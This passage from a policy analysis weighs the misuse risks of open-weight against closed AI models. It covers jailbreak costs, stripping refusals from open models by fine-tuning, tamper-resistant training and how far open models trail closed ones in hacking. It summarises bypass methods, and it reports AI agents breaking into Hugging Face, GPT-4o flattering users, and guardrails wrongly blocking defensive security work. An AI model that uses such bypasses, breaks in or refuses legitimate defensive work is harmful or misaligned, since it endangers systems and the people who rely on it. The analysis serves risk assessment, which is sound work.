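The usual reply to Sanfilippo is that a closed developer can correct its mistakes by fixing a model's safeguards, banning users or withdrawing the model. In June 2026 Anthropic showed that withdrawal works. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a bypass method. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shut off both models by the next day, and R Street says they stayed down worldwide for 18 days.

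But withdrawal affects only a company's own customers, as Krikorian objects. It cannot disable stolen weights running on someone else's computers or stop people from using a substitute. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order, and R Street reports that within weeks hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip its safety controls. These limits of withdrawal do little to support the case against frontier developers, since the substitute was an open-weight model.

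The reply also depends on the company noticing a problem in time. Anthropic took until late July to find break-ins that had begun in April. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and moved its weights to restricted storage, but it did not stop all training and use of the model until 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended.

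## The view that open release adds little danger or reduces it

Some people argue that open release adds little to what criminals can already do. Others argue that it makes the world safer because it helps defenders and keeps a few companies from controlling AI.

The argument that open release adds little danger is in tension with the argument that it reduces danger. If a model is no better at finding software flaws than the tools attackers already have, it is not much use to defenders either. As open models improve, the first argument weakens and the second strengthens.

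### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models and checks seven published studies against those steps. One is Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing, the use of scam emails tailored to the recipient.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Hazell does this clearly, describing low-skilled criminals who plan a scam and leave the writing to a language model.
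2. Establish how much harm the threat does without open models. Hazell gives examples of successful scams but does not estimate how much damage they do overall.
3. Examine the defences that already exist. Email services and operating systems filter out many scams, and Hazell says little about how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond that, compared with older tools and closed models. Hazell does not show that emails written by an open model get past filters that would stop other scam emails.
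5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Hazell discusses some AI-based defences but not whether they are needed.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Hazell does not consider, for instance, that scam emails may already be cheap to write without AI.

Kapoor and colleagues say that Hazell's study does not show an increased risk to society from open models, though they do not say that Hazell was wrong. If filters stop 99 of every 100 scam emails, whoever wrote them, more persuasive writing matters only for the one that gets through. A model that lets a criminal send ten times as many emails is a bigger problem, unless the filters also get better at spotting bulk mail. A closed model might also write the same emails, since a good scam email looks much like ordinary business correspondence.

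Six of the seven studies were incomplete in this way. The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, most of which came from the openly available Stable Diffusion image models. Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two harms themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and many run on a laptop or phone. So even by this method, the claim that open release adds little danger is false for some harms.

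Özcan and colleagues warn against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the models of those years were not very dangerous. They are much weaker evidence about the next, more capable model.

### What has changed since 2024

The US government once took a similar view. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) for President Biden. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

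Much of the evidence behind that finding is out of date. In 2024 NTIA stated that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a label OpenAI uses for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

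Hacking has changed even more. NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might help hackers most with phishing and similar tricks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. They estimated that the risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and not lose ground dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since UK AISI began testing, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later gave strong hacking abilities to anyone who could run it.

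NTIA's conclusion is not a judgment on the models of 2026, though none of this proves that restrictions are now justified. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had released the models.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Governments treat most general-purpose technologies this way, and it works well when they can correct a mistake later. They cannot do that with open weights, which is a problem for people who want regulators to wait for strong evidence. The commentary also relies on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which was easier to defend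 in August 2025 than it is now. As a more cautious fallback, it proposes requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release and to document how they weighed the foreseeable risks.

### A baseline that keeps rising

To meet NTIA's test for marginal risk, an open model had to add risk compared with each of three things: closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models that people could already download. The third comparison makes sense for a regulator deciding about a single release, because blocking a model that adds no risk to what is already available wouldn't make anyone safer. But if regulators apply it to one release after another, the total risk can keep growing even if each model adds only a little.

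Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, and six successive open-weight releases each add one percentage point. A regulator that allows any release adding less than 1.5 points over the best existing open model would approve all six. The chance of success would then be 8%, so 1,000 attempts would produce 80 successful attacks instead of 20, even though the regulator never approved a large increase.

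OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. They compared gpt-oss with several models, including three Chinese open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological risk, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well. By this measure gpt-oss added little, but existing capability was already high, since the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate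 for human experts.

One way to stop the baseline from rising is to hold it constant. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without any use of language models as its baseline, estimated from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement. In the invented example, a regulator might allow a model to raise the attacker's chance to at most three points above the level without AI, which would stop the fourth release. The fourth developer could fairly object that the first three releases had caused most of the increase, and that blocking its model would prevent only one more point.

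A regulator needs to compare a model with the previous release, to see what blocking it would achieve, and with a world without AI, to see how far the danger has grown. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. But they also propose lighter checks for open models that are well below the closed frontier, so each frontier advance makes the open models behind it look safer than they are. An open model a year behind would get the lighter checks even if the closed models of a year ago were already dangerous.

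### Help for defenders

The best-known case for openness as a form of protection is an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July 2026. The original, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed after the letter was first published. The later list also included Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

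The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against a ban for three main reasons:

- attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks;
- outsiders can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop better safeguards;
- closed models can be breached or misused too, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

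Nvidia is one of many signatories that would profit if people used more open models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run them, and many software companies would like an alternative to paying closed developers. Nvidia also has financial ties to other signatories, so they are less independent of one another than a count of signatures would imply. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Nvidia News Stories Of 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia committed $100 billion to OpenAI and announced plans to invest billions in Intel and Nokia. All three companies later signed the letter. OpenAI earns much of its money from closed models, but the letter does not oblige anyone to publish weights, so signing did little to threaten that income.

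Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in what Willison describes as his first tweet. Financial Express reported in *Jensen Huang resigns from NVIDIA, Colette Kress appointed as Interim CEO* that he resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia gave no reason.

An incident from the same month illustrates the signatories' first argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails misclassified this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues had described the underlying difficulty two years earlier. Attackers and defenders both search code for flaws, so a company that monitors its model cannot easily tell them apart. An attacker would also choose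 a model that did the job over stronger ones that refused, as Hugging Face did.

The case shows that closed models can fail defenders in an emergency, but it is not evidence that open models prevent attacks, because Hugging Face used them to investigate a break-in that had already happened. Developers of closed models could fix part of the problem by verifying defenders in advance and giving them versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had already done something like this with Claude Mythos Preview.

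The second argument, about safeguards, is less convincing. Open weights help safety researchers because some of their methods require direct access to a model's parameters. But if researchers find a better safeguard for an open model, a criminal can keep using the old copy. Amodei replied to the letter that openness seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

Even where open models help defenders, they may help attackers more. Tse and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open models gain new abilities and reach attackers. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers know of 20 flaws in a popular program that its makers don't know about. Someone then publishes an open model that lets anyone find 100 flaws, including those 20, and the makers fix 90 before attackers can exploit them. If only half the program's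 users install the fixes in time, the average user is left with 55 exploitable flaws, up from 20, even though the makers were faster than the attackers. If 95% install them, the average falls to 14.5 and the release has made users safer.

Suppose instead that the makers get the same model through a closed programme and attackers do not get it. The makers again fix 90 of the 100 flaws, which should include about 18 of the 20 that attackers know. Even if only half the users update, the average user is left with 11 of those 20. In this example, most of the benefit to defenders comes from having a capable model, and they can have one without anyone publishing its weights. UK AISI describes this as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

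The argument that open models help defenders is strongest for people and organisations that such programmes leave out, like a small hospital, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a company in a country the US government distrusts. Even paying customers can lose access, as they did when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in the same way.

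How quickly defenders can respond also depends on the kind of attack. A software company can sometimes write a fix within hours and send it to millions of machines, although many owners will install it late. Amodei argued that a defence against a biological attack could take years. The signatories' main example of defence is software security, and their argument would need separate evidence to apply to biology.

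### Concentration of power

The letter's last argument is about who controls AI. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies depend on AI but must rent it from a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, whereas people who download a model can change its behaviour. They also worry that if thousands of products depend on a single model, one weakness could affect them all, as when security flaws in widely used processors exposed computers around the world in 2018.

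In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting smaller open models without offering a supervised alternative would push people in poorer countries towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that nobody monitors. Most of these countries lack the hardware to train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Other countries can run and adapt smaller open models on ordinary servers.

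The evidence for this displacement is mixed. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These cases show that people get around restrictions on technology they want, but not that restricting open weights would increase deliberate harm, since an employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a report is not trying to harm anyone. Gomes also accepts that the openness that helps poorer countries lets people remove safeguards, and proposes building checks into AI chips, with an international body overseeing them.

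Concentration of power matters for misuse if the person misusing AI runs a government or a large company. Open weights offer some protection because people can keep using a model even if those in power want to take it away. Hardware limits this protection, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open models are unlikely to reduce the concentration of chips and computing power. The protection also depends on someone continuing to publish good models, and Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max shows that this is not guaranteed. Open weights also would not remove the advantage of a government with the kind of secret, stronger model that Amodei fears.

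## How well safeguards hold on open and closed models

The added danger of an open release depends partly on how much misuse the safeguards on closed models prevent. If a closed model's safeguards are easy to get past, an attacker gains little by switching to a model that has none. Tests from 2026 found that the leading open-weight models had weak safeguards even before the models were altered. They also found that safeguards on closed models varied hugely in strength, and that one closed model's safeguards cost less than $100 to break.

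### Why access to the weights defeats refusals

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including how diseases spread and how software fails. Developers later train it on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, including refusals. This changes how the model responds but erases little of what it has learned, so a model that refuses to help attack a server still has the knowledge it would need to help.

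Training a model to refuse requests changes its behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can therefore undo the refusals without teaching the model anything new, which takes far less work than training a model from scratch. They can also do it on their own computer, where nobody sees the failed attempts.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on this problem in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They report that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that retrains a model to process invoices might weaken them by accident. They conclude that someone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model. The 22 people who wrote the review include a researcher at Hugging Face, so these views are not held only by people who distrust open models.

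In Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic's researchers removed its refusals, it declined only 6% of such requests, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash declined 14%.

ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* breaks down the first figure by test set. The altered model refused about 3% and 2% of requests on two standard test sets and 12% on a third, an average of about 6%. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and scored only a few per cent lower on some of the hacking tests. The alteration took about 2,200 hours of processor time, which Anthropic valued at $4,400. Tom's Hardware attributes that cost to the Flash version, while ITmedia does not distinguish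 between the two models.

Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test, so a false claim would be easy to expose. The result also fits the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face.

If 100 people download a copy that somebody else has altered, the $4,400 works out to $44 each, and the downloaders pay none of it. A refusal rate measured on release day is therefore a poor guide to how an open model will behave for someone determined to misuse it. The rate still matters for people who use the original version and would give up after a refusal.

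### Open models as released

Two organisations tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and their results appear to conflict. SaferAI found that the model refused none of its hacking or biology tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests and some sensitive questions about biology.

The difference probably comes from what the testers asked. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose, because much of what hackers do is also ordinary security work. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model 10 practical tasks that required building an attack on a known software flaw, with up to 300 messages exchanged on each.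 CAISI did not state a malicious purpose in these tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

SaferAI's tasks seem to have been closer to the second kind. The Next Web describes them as offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model trained mainly to recognise stated bad intentions could refuse most of CAISI's 30 requests and still help with all of SaferAI's tasks.

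CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a high score doesn't show that the answers would be useful.

The practical tasks are a better test of misuse risk, since an attacker has no reason to declare a criminal purpose. But refusing such tasks can also block legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. A company's security team could run into the same refusals, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

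GLM-5.3's refusals also depended on the type of test. It refused about as often as Claude on lists of harmful requests, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it refused none of the offensive tasks in simulated attacks run by Irregular. Irregular has also worked for Anthropic, but its result agrees with what SaferAI and CAISI saw in the model's previous version.

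Anthropic's widely quoted success rates of 64% to 100% for bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards come from three tests. A deceptive description of the task worked 64% of the time on the unaltered model, and another simple technique worked 92% of the time. The 100% came from the version without refusals, so, as ITmedia cautions, it does not mean that the original model's safeguards always fail.

Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Claude's advantage here is real, because outsiders do not have its weights and cannot alter them, but the result is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic trains its models to refuse better than Z.ai does. Similarly, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters in place and GLM-5.2 without any. An attacker would encounter the models this way, but the American models' better results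 may be due as much to the filters as to the models. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which might have refused more.

Open models vary in how well they resist jailbreaks. In an evaluation from autumn 2025, CAISI applied a common jailbreak to the most secure of three DeepSeek models, and the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The figure for the American comparison models was 8%, and the evaluation's American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 later resisted jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. So careful training can make an open model harder to misuse through prompts alone. CAISI warns that its figures are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it did not remove the trained refusals.

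### Breaking closed models

In July 2026, the non-profit Far.ai tested four closed models to estimate the cost of jailbreaking each one, and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers split known jailbreaks into components, wrote software that recombined them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. The cost is what an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which the researchers defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as hacking or biology.

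| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that works in every area tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | none found; probably over $14,000 |

By this measure, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost far less than the $4,400 Anthropic spent removing refusals from a GLM-5.3 model. An attacker who had to pay for either one might well prefer the closed model, if the jailbreak still worked and xAI did not notice the attack.

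The prices do not include building software like Far.ai's, which an attacker would need, or the risk of being banned for sending thousands of suspicious prompts. However, the estimates assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, Far.ai found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it added expert knowledge. It held some attacks back from the test and says that having no known universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure. Far.ai had also worked with OpenAI on the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5, so it is not entirely independent of one of the two companies that did best.

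According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about testing at UK AISI, experts with more time found universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had examined. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Davies credits engineering for the improvement, because more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance.

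Seven hours is not long for a skilled, determined attacker, but it may deter a casual one, and it gives the company more time to notice the attack. Far.ai found a known defence for every weakness, and other developers already use those defences, which suggests that the weaker companies could catch up. If so, Grok 4.5 was easy to break because xAI had invested too little in safeguards, and offering a model only through an API does not guarantee that its developer has protected it well.

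The developer of a closed model can block jailbreaks, ban accounts and restore an older version of the model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. This was not a case of misuse, but a company could respond to misuse the same way. Far.ai says in an earlier post, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, that OpenAI and Google made fixes after it reported problems with their models. OpenAI cannot roll back or fix downloaded copies of gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

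The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much harm a company could prevent by fixing a jailbreak quickly. In that example, the closed model's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts, and the model added 5 successful attacks among 1,000 would-be attackers. The weaker open model added 36. Suppose the attackers are spread evenly over a year and all of them obtain a jailbreak that beats the closed model's safeguards 75% of the time. While the jailbreak works, the closed model adds attacks at a rate of 75 a year. If the company blocks it after a month, the total for the year is about 11. The closed model adds more attacks than the open one only if the jailbreak keeps working for more than about five months.

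Those five months could easily pass if the company never learns of the jailbreak. A criminal who finds one has a strong reason to keep it secret, and a company that does little monitoring may not notice. A closed model's advantage is therefore largest when its developer looks for misuse and acts quickly, and no technical feature of the model guarantees that the developer will do so.

### Training meant to survive tampering

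Some researchers are trying to develop safeguards that still work after someone retrains the model. One method, called unlearning, trains the model to lose dangerous knowledge instead of just declining to share it. Another simulates hostile retraining during development to make the finished model harder to change. A third teaches the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that a criminal who gets past its refusals receives instructions that do not work.

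Researchers often measure these defences by how many training steps they survive. In each step, the training software shows the model a batch of examples and slightly adjusts its weights. A defence that survives 50 steps is close to useless, since an ordinary fine-tuning run may take hundreds or thousands.

A review by Casper and colleagues found that such defences do much worse when outsiders test them. The inventors often report that a model withstands thousands or even tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Other teams have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of training steps, and the longest that any defence lasted in the outside tests the review found was several hundred steps.

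Part of this gap may come from the difference between counting steps and counting examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would be 9,600 examples, within the range the inventors claim, so the gap doesn't show that they exaggerate a hundredfold. But the typical result of dozens of steps is poor in either unit.

Safeguards that survive repeated retraining usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A company that competes on benchmark scores and convenience has little reason to accept this damage, particularly if no law requires the safeguards.

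Data filtering has withstood more training, in some tests thousands of steps, because the model never learned the dangerous material. Even so, Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Anthropic's cost of $4,400 was much higher, perhaps partly because the GLM-5.3 models are so large. The attacker also needs suitable training data, and according to the review, it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. A great deal of hacking material is public.

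Most of the tests try only fine-tuning, although there are other ways to alter a model, and a defence that stops one kind of alteration can fail against another. Developers rarely publish such tests before release. To the reviewers' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported the results of fine-tuning it to be harmful.

Casper and colleagues suggest that models might resist tampering better if developers built in that resistance during pretraining, when a model acquires its knowledge. But they say it is not yet clear whether anyone can make tampering hard enough to be a real barrier to misuse. For the models available in late 2026, it is safer to assume that a determined person with the weights can remove the refusals.

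Developers can avoid the problem with a split deployment, in which users download part of the model and the rest stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still see and refuse requests. This slows the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. A split deployment is also not an open-weight release in the usual sense, since nobody outside the developer can run the whole model. Casper and colleagues discuss it as a possible stage before full release.

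Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Baptista and Chen reported in August that the company would limit its most sensitive hacking functions to verified users in a "trusted access" programme. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the ongoing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require from organisations using their strongest hacking models. Z.ai could enforce its restriction while it alone ran the model. After it published the weights, anyone with the right equipment could run GLM-5.3 without its permission.

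### What it takes to run a large model privately

The hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 is expensive. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, so the two should be the same size. SecureWorld's *Alert* gives 744 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, while Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) gives 753 billion. The difference is too small to affect who can run it.

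CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter, a format in which the weights fill about 750 gigabytes of memory. A top graphics card for home computers has about 32 gigabytes. The model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to produce each word or part of a word, which reduces the calculation, but the whole model still has to be in memory. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would shrink them to about 375 gigabytes and make the model's output somewhat worse. An enthusiast could fit the compressed model into the ordinary memory of a powerful workstation, where it would run slowly.

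Tom's Hardware estimates that running the model at a useful speed takes eight Nvidia H200 processors. Together these have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and the text the model is processing. The magazine's figure of 306 gigabytes for the weights is too low for the full model but close to what GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would need. Eight H200s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy but about $30 an hour to rent.

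From this, Tom's Hardware calculates that generating 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422. It concludes the danger may be less attainable than Anthropic would like people to think. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the processors generate a single stream of text at 100 tokens a second. Such a machine can usually handle many requests at once, so a group running several agents in parallel would pay much less per token.

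An actual attack may also need far less computing. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash combined known flaws, including one in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. ITmedia reports that this took 20 minutes of human work and eight hours of machine time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. Eight hours on eight rented H200s would cost about $240, if they ran the model equally fast. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, but a teenager might hesitate to spend it and would probably lack the expertise of the Anthropic researchers who did the human work.

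Misusing an open model also takes skill, because the user has to get several processors working together, connect the model to the tools it needs and recognise when its output is wrong. They don't have to remove the model's refusals themselves if someone has already uploaded a copy without them. Renting processors leaves a payment record, although the rental company won't normally read the model's output.

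People without the hardware to run an open model can use a company that hosts one. This is cheap and needs little skill, but the host can choose to filter requests, keep records and close accounts, as the provider of a closed model can. A criminal who uses a host therefore gives up much of the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

Hardware is hardly a barrier for tasks that a small model does well, such as writing scam emails, because small models run on a laptop. Hardware matters most for the harms that require the largest models. In the invented example, the open model added 36 successful attacks when all 1,000 would-be attackers could run it. If only 100 had the money and skill to run it, it would add 3.6, fewer than the closed model's 5. But those 100 would be the best-funded and most skilled attackers, so each of their attacks might do more damage.

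## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability

An attacker who runs a large open-weight model in private still has a weaker tool than the best closed models. How much protection this gives depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag for hacking at four to seven months, but it is shorter for some kinds of attack and longer for others.

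### Turning scores into months

To estimate a lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates:

*capability lag = release date of open model − release date of earliest closed model with an equal score*

For example, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about four months earlier, in February.

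Evaluators need a common scale to compare models that have taken different tests. CAISI's method draws on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solved and how hard those tasks were. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1).

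Chance can distort the results of a small test. Suppose a model solves 42 of 70 tasks, or 60%. On another 70 tasks of the same difficulty, it could easily score 11 points higher or lower. If closed models were improving by three points a month, an 11-point difference would shift the estimated lag by almost four months in either direction. Giving every model the same tasks removes part of this error, because an unusually easy set helps all of them. But evaluators often run long tests only ten times per model, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

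A test can also be too easy to reveal a lag. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of 30 school mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5%. Both models solved nearly every problem, so a lag calculated from those scores would be close to zero even if the real lag were large.

Restricted releases also make the lag hard to measure, because it is unclear which date to count from. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to selected defenders in April and sells it to everyone in July, and an open model matches it in September. The lag is eight months if it measures technical progress, five if it measures the defenders' head start, and two if it measures how long ordinary customers had the closed model first. If the company never sells the model, most people will first get that level of ability from the open one.

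Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, gave it only to selected partners, and kept improving it. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, an early version finished a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. An open model that finished four would match the early version and trail the later one. With so few attempts, though, the two versions might not differ in ability.

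### UK AISI's estimate

The most detailed public estimate is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in security, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. But the top level had only eight tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

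The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

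UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines these results. Four months is the lag on the short tasks and seven is the lag on the network attack, so the range is not a margin of error. The institute gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. Seven months also understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks, because it did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

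UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. It used the same 70 of its current 96 tasks so that it could compare models from different years. But the 2025 tests were internal, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that the lag has narrowed.

A shorter lag in months does not always mean a smaller difference in ability, because closed models improve faster at some times than at others. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports a February estimate by UK AISI that the length of hacking tasks closed models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, closed models can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as those an open model four months behind can complete, and 2.8 times as long if the open model is seven months behind.

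Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, so the gap in June was probably larger than this. The Decoder reports that the security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, the model GLM-5.2 had only just matched.

The open models were also cheaper to run. UK AISI compared them with closed models of similar ability, using the prices that developers advertised:

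| Open model and closed model | One 100-million-token network attack | One short task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

Low prices can partly make up for a lack of ability. For the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 51%. But if the model always got stuck at the same step, the extra attempts would achieve nothing.

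UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adjust its software to maximize their performance. A real attack would be harder than the simulated one, because the simulated network had no staff defending it, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. This affects open and closed models alike, so it matters more for judging how dangerous the models are than how far the open ones trail.

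### Kimi K3 and the jump of spring 2026

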